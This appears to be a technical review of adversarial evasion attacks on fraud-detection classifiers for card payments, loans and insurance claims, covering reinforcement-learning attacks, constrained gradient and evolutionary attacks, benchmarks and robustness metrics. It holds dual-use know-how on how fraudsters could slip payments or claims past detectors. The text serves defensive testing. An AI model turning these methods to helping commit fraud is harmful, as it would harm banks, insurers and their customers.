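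Someone attacking an image classifier can submit thousands of trial pictures before the real attack, but every query a card thief makes is an attempted fraud. He keeps the proceeds if the payment passes and loses the card if it fails. Each time, he must either repeat a pattern that has worked or risk a new one that might work better, a choice known as the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Attacks such as HopSkipJump suit him badly because they use many queries to bring a record closer to an original, and he has no original and doesn't need his payment to resemble one.

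FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding actions that succeed. Each payment is a complete round:

1. The attacker's neural network receives the known features of a card.
2. It outputs an average value for each controllable feature and a covariance matrix, which describes how those features vary together (higher amounts in luxury shops, for example).
3. The program draws values at random from the corresponding normal distribution and submits the payment.
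4. It receives a reward of $1 - f(x_c, x_k, x_u)$, which is 1 for an accepted payment and 0 for a blocked one.
5. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network so that rewarded choices become more likely, and limits the size of each adjustment to keep the learning stable.

PPO computes gradients only for the attacker's own network. It needs nothing from the bank except the decision to accept or block.

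Lunghi and colleagues tested the FRAUD-RLA attack on simulated card payments, on about 250,000 real payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, and on artificial clusters of points. For each dataset they trained a neural network and a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many separately trained decision trees. They added a rule that rejected any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values. They compared the attack with mimicry, which draws the controllable features from a statistical model of genuine payments. Mimicry had an advantage because it learned from at least 1,000 past transactions, while FRAUD-RLA used none.

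The table gives the share of frauds that passed when the thief controlled the least. In the simulated data, he could neither see nor change any feature based on the history of the card or terminal. In the real data, he controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and could not see the rest.

| Data and model | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
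| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On unaltered simulated payments, the two models performed about equally well, with the forest catching 82% of frauds and the network 81%. Under attack, the network missed almost every fraud, while the forest did little worse than it had against mimicry. Results were similar on the artificial clusters when the thief controlled a quarter of the features. The attack succeeded 84% to 96% of the time against the networks. Against the forests, it succeeded only 1% to 7% of the time where the two classes were well separated, but 61% where they overlapped.

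Control over the features mattered as much as the choice of model. When the thief could set every feature of a simulated payment, 75% of FRAUD-RLA's first 4,000 frauds passed the random forest, compared with 28% in the table. Mimicry reached 86% in that setting, and it usually beat FRAUD-RLA when the attacker controlled every feature. Few thieves can rewrite a card's history, so a bank that lets its test attack do so will be testing against an uncommon threat.

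The number of attempts matters too. At a 46% success rate, 300 attempted frauds mean 162 blocked payments and, under the rules of the experiment, 162 lost cards. At that rate, a thief with ten cards would run out after fewer than 20 attempts, before the program had learned much. Four thousand attempts are realistic only for an operation with a large supply of stolen cards.

Lunghi and colleagues do not present FRAUD-RLA as ready for use against a real bank. It does not handle category fields, limits on how often a card can be used, or feedback that takes investigators days to provide. In the real data, a mathematical transformation had hidden the meaning of most columns, so the researchers randomly assigned them as controllable, known or unknown. They also balanced the datasets so that half the payments were fraudulent. They argue that this does not directly affect the attack, but it does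 affect the classifier being attacked. The simulated forest's precision and recall imply that it would block about 4% of genuine payments, more than a bank's customers would probably tolerate. A live system would probably need a higher threshold, which would let more fraud through even without an attack.

### Attackers who have read the victim's history

Earlier researchers assumed an attacker who knew more and relied less on repeated attempts. They started with BankSealer, a system that profiles each customer's spending and ranks unusual transactions for analysts. Carminati, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *BankSealer*, report a detection rate of up to 98%, and a leading Italian bank deployed a version of the system.

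*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested BankSealer on data from one of the largest Italian banks. The attacker in the paper infects the victim's device with malware, reads past transactions, and generates frauds that blend in with the victim's habits. BankSealer looks for departures from those habits, so knowing them is about the most useful knowledge an attacker could have.

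In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues added a substitute model, which the attacker trains on a similar dataset. The attacker can freely choose the time and amount of each payment. Even the black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the bank's detection system or training data, has the victim's transaction history. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. Extra knowledge made little difference until the attacker knew everything about the system.

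FRAUD-RLA assumes an attacker without malware. Infecting a device and watching a customer's account takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card, so fewer criminals can do it, and on fewer accounts. Some banks also use features based on the terminal's history, which malware on the customer's device does not reveal. But an attacker with malware can practise in private, whereas a card thief learns by having cards blocked. A bank should therefore test the two attacks separately, giving the malware attacker the full account history but few tries, and the card thief many tries without that history.

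Nobody has established how many cards a thief would need. The 2023 survey notes that a thief with unlimited cards could use each one once, so delayed feedback would no longer hamper him. It adds that a bank stays exposed if it underestimates the threat, but if it overestimates the threat, it may accept a more robust but less accurate model that raises more false alarms and misses more frauds every day.

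### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff of Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers use simple tricks rather than the mathematical methods researchers use. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages (fake login pages) from their appearance. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers worked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and some are decades old.

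This is good evidence that attackers use crude evasion, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated evasion, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have confidently labelled a well-made adversarial example harmless, so the researchers would never have seen it, just as investigators never see a false claim that drops out of the top 200. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how attackers made the pages. In the slides for their 2023 talk, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

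Later sceptics have made a narrower version of the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, describes blind changes as the most practical attack because they require neither knowledge of the model nor queries. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic but white-box evasion as impractical, since anyone with that much access to a firm probably has an easier way to steal from it. Their ratings rest on judgement, supported by examples such as a test in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time and white-box attacks 100%.

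Raff and colleagues also show why a threat model should include the frequency of attacks. They consider a robust model that stops attacks that would always fool the normal one. If ordinary errors and successful attacks cost the same, the robust model is worth using as long as it loses no more than $z = Ap$ in accuracy, where $A$ is the normal model's accuracy and $p$ is the share of cases that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. They add that equal costs are unrealistic for lending, where a fraudster may move the money abroad at once. If a successful attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula with unequal costs would allow accuracy to fall to about 86%.

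Observed insurance fraud largely matches what the sceptics describe. Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. Those totals include Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July, so they are not comparable with the 12,700 claims worth £127 million reported for 2024 (Aviva, 2025). Excluding Direct Line, motor claims made up more than seven in ten cases, and the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39% as fraudsters moved from staged collisions to exaggerated repair, hire and injury costs. Detected home insurance fraud rose by 15% and often involved exaggerating a genuine claim. Aviva also reports more AI-generated images and doctored documents.

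Industry figures reported by the consumer group Which? show the same pattern. In one year, British insurers detected 48,800 motor frauds worth £501 million, of which 25,700 were exaggerated losses worth £407 million. Claimants can exaggerate a loss, for example by adding £2,000 to a repair bill, without knowing how a classifier works.

These figures count only the fraud that insurers caught, so they leave out any claim that fooled the model and everyone who checked it afterwards. Insurers also detect more fraud when they spend more on detection, as Aviva says it has done. The figures show that simple lies are common, but not how many of the liars had worked out which lies would pass.

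### Finding the same weakness by trial and error

Someone who changes one input field at a time and watches the model's output learns what a gradient would show, but more slowly. The weakness is in the model either way, so it can do harm even though real attackers don't use gradients. People have already evaded a commercial phishing detector with simple tricks, though the phishing pages don't show whether they found those tricks by probing the detector.

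The clearest evidence of successful probing comes from a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would not flag them. They could see only the probability that each detector returned. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Query counts were a poor measure of effort. The winning pair used the fewest queries but submitted their last entry on day 42, while the individual who came third had finished by day 12. The 9,982 queries in fourth place were automated and probably took little human effort.

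Most fraudsters work under worse conditions than the contestants, who saw exact scores, could try as often as they liked and risked nothing. Facebook's defences against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, make probing much harder. One layer blocks automated activity, and others check the account and its behaviour before a model examines the content. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer stopped him, and the same post may get different responses at different times. FRAUD-RLA shows that an attack can learn from yes-or-no answers alone, but its attack received those answers immediately and without error.

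Motor insurance applicants come closest to the contestants' position, because quotes are free and immediate and show a price. A driver who tries five plausible job titles, four mileages and two places to park overnight can see every combination with 40 quotes. An insurer can check its own records for how often one person requests quotes with different answers, and whether they buy the cheapest. Ghost brokers, who sell invalid or manipulated policies, can do the same for many customers. Aviva identified 7% more ghost-brokered policies in 2025, among more than 105,000 fraudulent applications of all kinds, but does not report how the brokers chose their answers.

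Trial and error is easy to simulate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) represents an attacker without gradients by keeping the structure of a gradient attack but picking the candidate changes at random. An insurer can do the same with the mutable fields for each row of the threat-model table. For the applicant, it can try every plausible combination of answers. A lone claimant gets one or two blind changes, so the tester should report the average result over many simulated claimants rather than the best alteration any of them finds. For a repairer or a ring, the attack should learn from each decision, and the tester should report its success after 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. The test should also include a white-box attack on the same fields. This represents an insider, and a large gap between its results and the others would show how much the firm relies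 on attackers not knowing its model.

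## Generating altered records that could really be submitted

An attack might lower a motor claim's fraud score by giving the claimant 1.3 cars, but no claimant could exploit this weakness, because the form accepts only whole numbers. The tester therefore needs to count only feasible records, which are altered records that break no rule of the data and that the attacker in the threat model could submit. The tester can check the rules after the attack or enforce them during it. On one set of loan records, enforcing them during the attack raised the number of successful attacks from about 4 to more than 2,800.

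### The rules a record must obey

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) divides the rules an altered record must satisfy into boundaries, types, relationships and immutability. Boundaries are the lowest and highest values a field can take. A claim amount, for example, cannot be negative. Types say whether a field holds a whole number, a decimal or a category. A one-hot category must have a single 1, so a card cannot be part Visa and part Mastercard. Relationships link fields. For example, total debt may have to equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber all the accounts on file. Immutability covers fields the attacker cannot change, such as a credit-bureau record.

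Standard attacks break relationships easily because they move each field separately. The monthly instalment on a loan of $L$ over $t$ months at a monthly interest rate $r$ is

$$\text{instalment} = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. Suppose a lower instalment improves the applicant's score, and an attack cuts the instalment to 300 without changing the other fields. No real application could contain that combination, because the lender's system calculates the instalment from those fields.

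To get an instalment of 300, the attacker has to change one of the other fields. The loan could fall to about 9,032, the rate could fall to about 0.42% a month, or the term could lengthen to nearly 41 months. But the lender sets the rate and may offer only 36 or 60 months, in which case the attacker would have to borrow 968 less. The tester should therefore recalculate the instalment rather than keep it fixed, as with the intervals that an insurer computes from the accident date.

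A feasible record may still look odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who slightly raises his declared income, so that it no longer fits his employment status or expenses. The record breaks no rule, but an underwriter might notice the mismatch.

Before the attack, the tester should run the rule checker on genuine records. If many of them fail, the rules are wrong. For example, a checker that requires an instalment to match the unrounded figure of 332.1431 would reject a loan whose instalment the lender had rounded to the cent. Limits on values can also be too strict. Simonetto and colleagues used the lowest and highest values in their training data, which is convenient but rules out a loan slightly larger than any the lender has made before.

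### Building the rules into the attack

Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD), the attack that Simonetto and colleagues designed, adds the rules to PGD. It subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss that the attack tries to raise:

$$\mathcal{L}'(x) = l(h(x), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

Here $l(h(x), y)$ is the error of the model $h$ on a record $x$ of true class $y$, and each $\omega_i$ is a rule. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it. For an instalment of 300 that should be 332.14, the penalty might be the difference, 32.14. The attack now follows a gradient that favours fooling the model and discourages breaking rules.

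Penalties were not enough by themselves. An earlier attack, CPGD, relied mainly on them, and on loan records from Lending Club it failed to lower the accuracy of any of five neural networks. CAPGD proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original record, then run the attack again from a random point within the budget.
2. Move the record along the gradient of the penalised loss and project it back into the budget.
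3. Blend this move with the previous one, with weights of 75% and 25%, so that the search keeps some momentum.
4. Repair the record by recalculating every field that an equation defines, such as the instalment.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if the loss has risen in fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps, or if its highest value has stopped improving.
6. After ten iterations, take the record with the highest loss. Count it as a success only if it obeys every rule, lies within the budget and fools the model.

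The repair in step 4 works only for equations. Only the penalties enforce rules such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", so some records still break these rules at the end, and step 6 counts those records as failed attacks.

The Lending Club data contain only loans that the company had granted, and the networks predicted which borrowers would default. Simonetto and colleagues froze 19 fields under the company's control and specified ten relationships between fields. They attacked only loans that had defaulted. The five networks flagged 66% to 70% of these before the attack. Afterwards, four flagged between 0.2% and 27.1%, and the fifth flagged 55.5%. Without the repair between steps, the networks flagged 4 to 24 percentage points more of the defaults. Removing the repair made almost no difference on the other datasets.

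Some equations are hard to solve for a single field. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with a refinement that pulls the record towards valid ones. The refinement uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data, and corrects the result to reduce rule violations. They warn that a record starting too far from valid ones may get stuck before it obeys the rules.

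MOEVA, the Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, searches without gradients. It creates altered copies of one record and scores each by how well it fools the model, how close it is to the original and how badly it breaks the rules. It then combines fields from the better copies, adds random changes and repeats with the survivors. Simonetto and colleagues ran 100 generations of 100 new copies, or 10,000 trials for each record. The search shows which feasible records the model would accept, but it gives little evidence of whether a borrower would find them, because no borrower could submit 10,000 applications.

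MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees. On the Lending Club networks it took 49 to 124 seconds, compared with 1 to 5 for CAPGD, and neither attack was always stronger. One network still flagged 2.6% of defaults after CAPGD and 24.1% after MOEVA, while another flagged 27.1% after CAPGD and 10.7% after MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined them in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and tries MOEVA only on the records CAPGD could not flip. CAA is the standard attack in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a public benchmark for neural networks on tabular data.

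Combining a gradient attack with a search matters most when the gradient attack fails. On a network traffic dataset with 360 rules, the gradient attack CAPGD flipped no decisions by any of the five networks, while the search attack MOEVA reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. A lender whose gradient attack finds no feasible flips should run a search before concluding that there are none.

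### The same model under four protocols

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the treatment of rules affects a robustness test. They used four public datasets that differ in how many rules the tester can write.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Frauds or defaults | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments with anonymised columns | 284,807 | 0.17% | None |
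| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories; no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club | Loans, repaid or defaulted | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula; open accounts within total accounts; valid loan term |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories; ranges for amount and location |

They took a tenth of each dataset, kept a fifth of that for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The models were a small neural network, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. The main attack was CAPGD with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They ran it on the neural network under four protocols:

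- Protocol A ignores the rules.
- Protocol B uses the altered records from A and filters out those that break a rule.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack. On Lending Club data it recalculates the instalment, and on the two payment datasets with categories it restores a single valid category.
- Protocol C2 adds a mask to C1. The mask multiplies each proposed change by 1 if the attacker controls the field and by 0 otherwise.

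In C2 the mask comes before the repair, so the instalment still follows the loan amount even though the borrower cannot set it directly.

Zeng and colleagues count an altered record as a feasible flip if it changes the model's prediction and breaks none of the rules. The counts in the table are averages over the three seeds, so they have decimals.

| Dataset | PR-AUC unaltered | PR-AUC in A | PR-AUC in C1 | PR-AUC in C2 | Feasible flips in A and B | Feasible flips in C1 | Feasible flips in C2 |
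|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club data, the attack under Protocol B flipped thousands of decisions, but only about four of the flips were feasible. The other altered records had an instalment that did not match the loan or broke some other rule. Most of the flips became feasible once the attack recalculated the instalment at every step, so a lender that used only Protocol B might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

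The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because protocols A and B use CAPGD without enforcing any rules. The version Simonetto and colleagues published has both penalties and repairs. Even when they removed the repair between steps, it flipped more than half of the correctly flagged defaults on three of the five networks. The figure of 3.7 therefore shows the result of running an attack without any loan rules and then filtering its output.

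### Why freezing fields had opposite effects

On Lending Club data, freezing fields left the total number of flips almost unchanged but made all of them feasible. In C1, without the frozen fields, 2,071.0 flips were feasible. These were 73.2% of the total, which was therefore about 2,829 (2,071.0 / 0.732). In C2, with the fields frozen, all 2,832.3 flips were feasible. The attacker had fewer options in C2 and produced more feasible flips, but hardly any more flips overall.

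The likely reason is that C1 repairs only the instalment. The attack can still raise a borrower's number of open accounts above their total number of accounts, which breaks another rule. Both fields come from a credit bureau, so a mask that freezes them prevents this violation. The attack could evidently still make the network misclassify records without changing either field.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask removed nearly all the flips. The same division gives about 198 flips in C1, of which 93.7 were feasible, and 4.3 in C2. PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to the 0.433 on unaltered payments. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on fields the payer cannot change, unlike the Lending Club network, which relies on fields the borrower can change.

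This comparison is the most useful result in *FraudBench* for a firm judging its own risk. The same network on the same payments scores 0.079 or 0.412 depending on who is attacking it, and 0.412 is closer to what an ordinary card thief could do. But the accuracy of that figure depends on the mask, which Zeng and colleagues call conservative. A bank that mistakenly froze a field thieves can change would get an equally reassuring score.

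The Lending Club network's PR-AUC of 0.105 is well below the score of about 0.20 that a random ranking would get. If a fifth of loans default and a model ranks every default below every repaid loan, PR-AUC is about 0.11. The attack had therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, and PR-AUC could hardly fall any further. That is why A, C1 and C2 have the same score although they produced 3.7, 2,071.0 and 2,832.3 feasible flips respectively.

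### Model rankings and defences

Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs no gradients, to compare the neural network with tree models. They ran it only under protocols A and B. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under A, at 0.109, against 0.063 for the ensemble and 0.037 for XGBoost. Under B the order reversed, with 0.548 for XGBoost, 0.516 for the ensemble and 0.432 for the network. On Lending Club data, XGBoost ranked first under A and the ensemble ranked first under B. XGBoost ranked first under both protocols on the other two datasets.

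The reversal is real, but Protocol B is probably a poor measure of robustness. The neural network's 0.432 is almost exactly its score on unaltered payments. In the CAPGD test, practically none of the altered IEEE-CIS and Sparkov records were feasible, so Protocol B should have had almost nothing to score. Yet the PR-AUC under Protocol B equals the unaltered score to three decimals on both datasets. The simplest explanation is that the benchmark scored the original record wherever the altered one was infeasible. If so, Protocol B mostly ranks the models by how well they perform without an attack.

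A tester can guard against this misreading by including a run in which the attack changes nothing. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes such a run, called the "identity attack". If the filtered score matches the score from that run, the filter has removed the attack from the test.

Zeng and colleagues compared defences under C2 on the three datasets with rules. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. A filter that clipped values more than three standard deviations from the average did not help on any of them, as expected when the attack moves each field by at most 0.1. The ensemble scored 0.108, 0.030 and 0.093, but these figures are hard to interpret because it contains a tree model and the benchmark's only attack under C2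 needs gradients.

### What the feasible flips leave out

Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction as a flip. CAPGD raises the model's error whatever the true class, so it pushes defaulted loans towards "will repay" and repaid loans towards "will default", which no borrower wants. Four-fifths of the loans in the data were repaid. If the flips were spread in the same proportion, a borrower might want only about 570 of the 2,832. The published results do not give the true split, which could be quite different. Simonetto and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only defaults that the model had caught. An insurer can likewise use only false claims that its model has flagged as starting points.

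The number of records attacked is also missing, so a lender cannot turn the 2,832 flips into an attack success rate. The test data should contain about 26,800 loans, so the flips could be a tenth of them or most of a smaller sample.

A budget of 0.1 prevents an attacker in this test from ever claiming a different category, although a real applicant could do so with one click. One category's column can fall from 1 to 0.9 while another rises from 0 to 0.1, but the repair then sets the column with the highest value to 1, and that column is always the original category's. All the feasible flips on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov must therefore come from small changes to numbers.

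On Lending Club data, the category rule covers only the loan term. Zeng and colleagues say a borrower can influence the loan's purpose. If the mask lets that field change, an altered loan could have a purpose that is nine-tenths home improvement and one-tenth holiday and still pass as feasible. The repair also comes after the projection into the budget, so a recalculated instalment can fall slightly outside it. CAPGD as first published checks the budget again at the end. Before acting on a count like 2,832, a lender should look at which fields changed in a sample of the flipped records.

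Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for very rare frauds. Only about ten frauds appear in 2% of the CCFD data, so the network's PR-AUC under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262 around an average of 0.598. The use of ten attack steps is less of a concern, because when Simonetto and colleagues increased CAPGD from 10 to 100 iterations, accuracy fell by at most another 3.5 points on any network.

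For insurers and lenders, the most serious gap in *FraudBench* is that no attack on tree models, the kind they are most likely to use, builds the rules into its search. MOEVA could do this, but Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work. Their partial check with HopSkipJump suggests that testing with Square Attack alone is not enough. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The two figures may not be comparable, because HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction instead of searching within a fixed budget. Still, a bank that saw only the Square Attack result would have had no reason to test further.

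Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test rather than a model of attack cost. A feasible change that flips the classifier's decision may also be harmless. The borrower who lowers his instalment to 300 by asking for 9,032 would owe less, and the lender may be right to approve the smaller loan.

### Two attacks described as attacks on insurers

None of the *FraudBench* datasets contains insurance claims. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, report an attack that gets false claims past a fraud model 99% of the time. Despite the title, the data appear to be motor claims, because the fields that most influence the models' predictions include the vehicle claim and the severity of the incident. The dataset has 1,000 records, 200 of which were used for testing.

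The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Pang and Li also use a substitute fraud model to score each generated record, and reward the generator when the record gets the intended label. The attacker needs the target model's outputs but not its parameters. Pang and Li report the same 99% success rate against XGBoost and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

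The generator starts from random noise, so its records are not altered versions of real claims. The method does not check ranges, categories or links between fields, and it has no mask for details the insurer already holds, such as the policyholder's postcode. It is unclear what makes an invented record fraudulent. If the record looks like an honest claim, a fraud model may be correct to label it legitimate. The success rate counts batches of records that deceived the model, so it may differ from the share of individual claims that did.

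Pang and Li's comparison suggests that their test was too easy. Random noise with a budget of 0.5 reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 0.814 to 0.07, and the GAN reduced it to 0.01. Because noise did almost as much damage as the GAN, the result mostly shows that the model performs badly on records unlike any it has seen. A useful version of the test would start from real fraudulent claims that the model had flagged, let the generator change only the mutable fields, and reject every record that broke a rule.

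In the other case, a 2023 survey by Lunghi and colleagues mistakenly describes the target of a study of black-box attacks as "an insurance fraud detection system". The details it gives, including a German loan dataset and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software library, match *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), which is in its reference list. Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, attacked a loan application model and a fraud detection system in live use. They do not identify the fraud detection system or say that it belonged to an insurer.

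Their loan experiment is still useful to anyone setting up a test. They trained XGBoost on 1,000 German applications, treated the 300 risky ones as frauds, and set the threshold at 0.192 so that the model would catch most of them. They then ran three black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump, on the 82 it caught in the test data, using the library's default settings. None succeeded, because the library assumes a threshold of 0.5. An attack would stop once it had lowered a score from, say, 0.60 to 0.45, but the lender would still refuse the loan because 0.45 is above 0.192.

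With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, but 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, such as fractions in yes-or-no fields. Cartella and colleagues then corrected illegal values during the attack and froze four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. The success rate stayed at 100%. Changing only the status of the applicant's current account cut one application's risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, which was enough for it to pass. The *FraudBench* budget excludes this kind of lie, although a lender could check the status if it held the account.

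The live system was much harder to fool. Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the training data, built a substitute model, and used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions. The live model gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but it accepted only six, or 13.6%, without sending them to a human reviewer. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. An attacker with the same data could also do better, because Cartella and colleagues stopped altering each transaction once it passed the substitute's threshold. They propose aiming for a lower score next time, to allow for differences between the two models.

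## Reading the standard robustness scores

Of the 44 altered transactions in the live test by Cartella and colleagues, 80% got a lower risk score and 13.6% got through without a human review. A robustness score depends on what counts as a failure and which cases the tester includes, so two reports on the same model can look very different.

### One attack, three success rates

Dyrmishi and colleagues define the two most common scores for a set of $N$ altered records:

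$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{misclassified}}}{N}$$

The attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 1 if both are calculated on the same records. But a report may give the success rate for one group of records and robust accuracy for another.

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 700 of the frauds and 990 honest claims. It therefore classifies 98,710 claims correctly, an accuracy of 98.71%. An attack then gets half of the 700 detected frauds past the model. The honest claims are unchanged.

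| Claims counted | Misclassified after the attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 frauds caught before the attack | 350 | 50% | 50% |
| All 1,000 frauds | 650 | 65% | 35% |
| All 100,000 claims | 1,640 | 1.64% | 98.36% |

The 65% miss rate under attack includes 300 frauds that the model missed without any manipulation. The 1.64% overall error rate is useless for judging fraud detection, because almost all claims are honest. If manipulation let every fraud through, accuracy would fall only from 98.71% to 98.01%, while detection would fall from 70% to zero.

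An insurer needs to know recall under attack, the share of all frauds that the model still catches. This can be calculated from ordinary recall and the attack's success rate against detected frauds. If recall is 70% and the success rate is 50%, recall under attack is 0.70 × (1 − 0.50) = 35%, assuming that the frauds missed before the attack stay missed.

Even recall under attack doesn't account for the size of each claim. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only one measured success by the money a bank lost.

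### Robust PR-AUC

Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main score instead of accuracy. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that shows what it measures:

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim f(x)\mid y=1}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(f(x)>t)}\right]$$

Here $y=0$ means an honest claim, $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen fraud, $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of honest claims scoring above $t$, and $P(f(x)>t)$ is the share of all claims scoring above it. To calculate PR-AUC, the tester takes each fraud, flags every claim that scores at least as high, and finds the share of flagged claims that are honest. PR-AUC is 1 minus the average of those shares. Robust PR-AUC is PR-AUC recalculated after the attack.

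PR-AUC is most sensitive to mistakes near the top of the ranking because it divides by $P(f(x)>t)$. The insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and its investigators open the 200 highest-scoring files and find 60 frauds. If an attack moves the top-ranked fraud down one place, below an honest claim, precision at that fraud falls from 1 to 1/2, and PR-AUC falls by 0.005. If the attack instead moves a fraud from 200th place to 201st, precision there falls from 60/200 to 60/201, and PR-AUC falls by about 0.000015. The second change lowers PR-AUC by over 300 times less, even though it lets a fraud escape and the first does not affect which files investigators open.

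PR-AUC also doesn't depend on where a fixed threshold is set. Suppose every fraud scores between 0.55 and 0.65, every honest claim scores below 0.40, and an attack lowers all the fraud scores to between 0.41 and 0.49. The ranking is still perfect, so robust PR-AUC is 1, but a model with a threshold of 0.50 no longer catches any fraud. An insurer that always investigates the 200 highest-scoring claims would be unaffected.

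The share of frauds in the test data also affects precision. A model that flags 70% of frauds and 1% of honest claims has a precision of 41% when 1% of claims are fraudulent and 99% when half of them are. A robust PR-AUC from a balanced test set is therefore not comparable with one from real claims.

McDermott and colleagues dispute the common view that PR-AUC is generally the better score for rare events. They also prove that, under certain conditions, PR-AUC favours groups in which the event is more common. In one simulation, they gave two groups positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the small change in ranking that most improved overall PR-AUC. The gap between the groups widened, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates and closer to the theory where the rates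 differed more. An insurer with more fraud among broker-sold policies than among direct sales could therefore choose the model with the best robust PR-AUC and end up with weaker protection in direct sales. The insurer can check for this by calculating recall under attack separately for each channel.

### Can an attacked model look better?

Luciano and colleagues write that they "demonstrate" that predictions from an attacked claims system may be more accurate and have better statistical properties than those from an unattacked one, but their paper contains no experiment. They rely on the panda picture, where the network was more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one, and on a companion paper about mammograms. If their claim is correct, an insurer could not rely on ordinary performance checks to notice an attack.

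The companion paper, *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023), does contain an experiment, in which altered mammograms make a benign tumour look malignant so that a patient can claim more. The experiment does not support the claim about accuracy. Under a PGD attack, the network's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 51.2% as the budget rose from zero to 0.010. Under a different attack, the network's confidence in its answer for a single picture sometimes rose, but higher confidence in a wrong diagnosis is not a better statistical fit.

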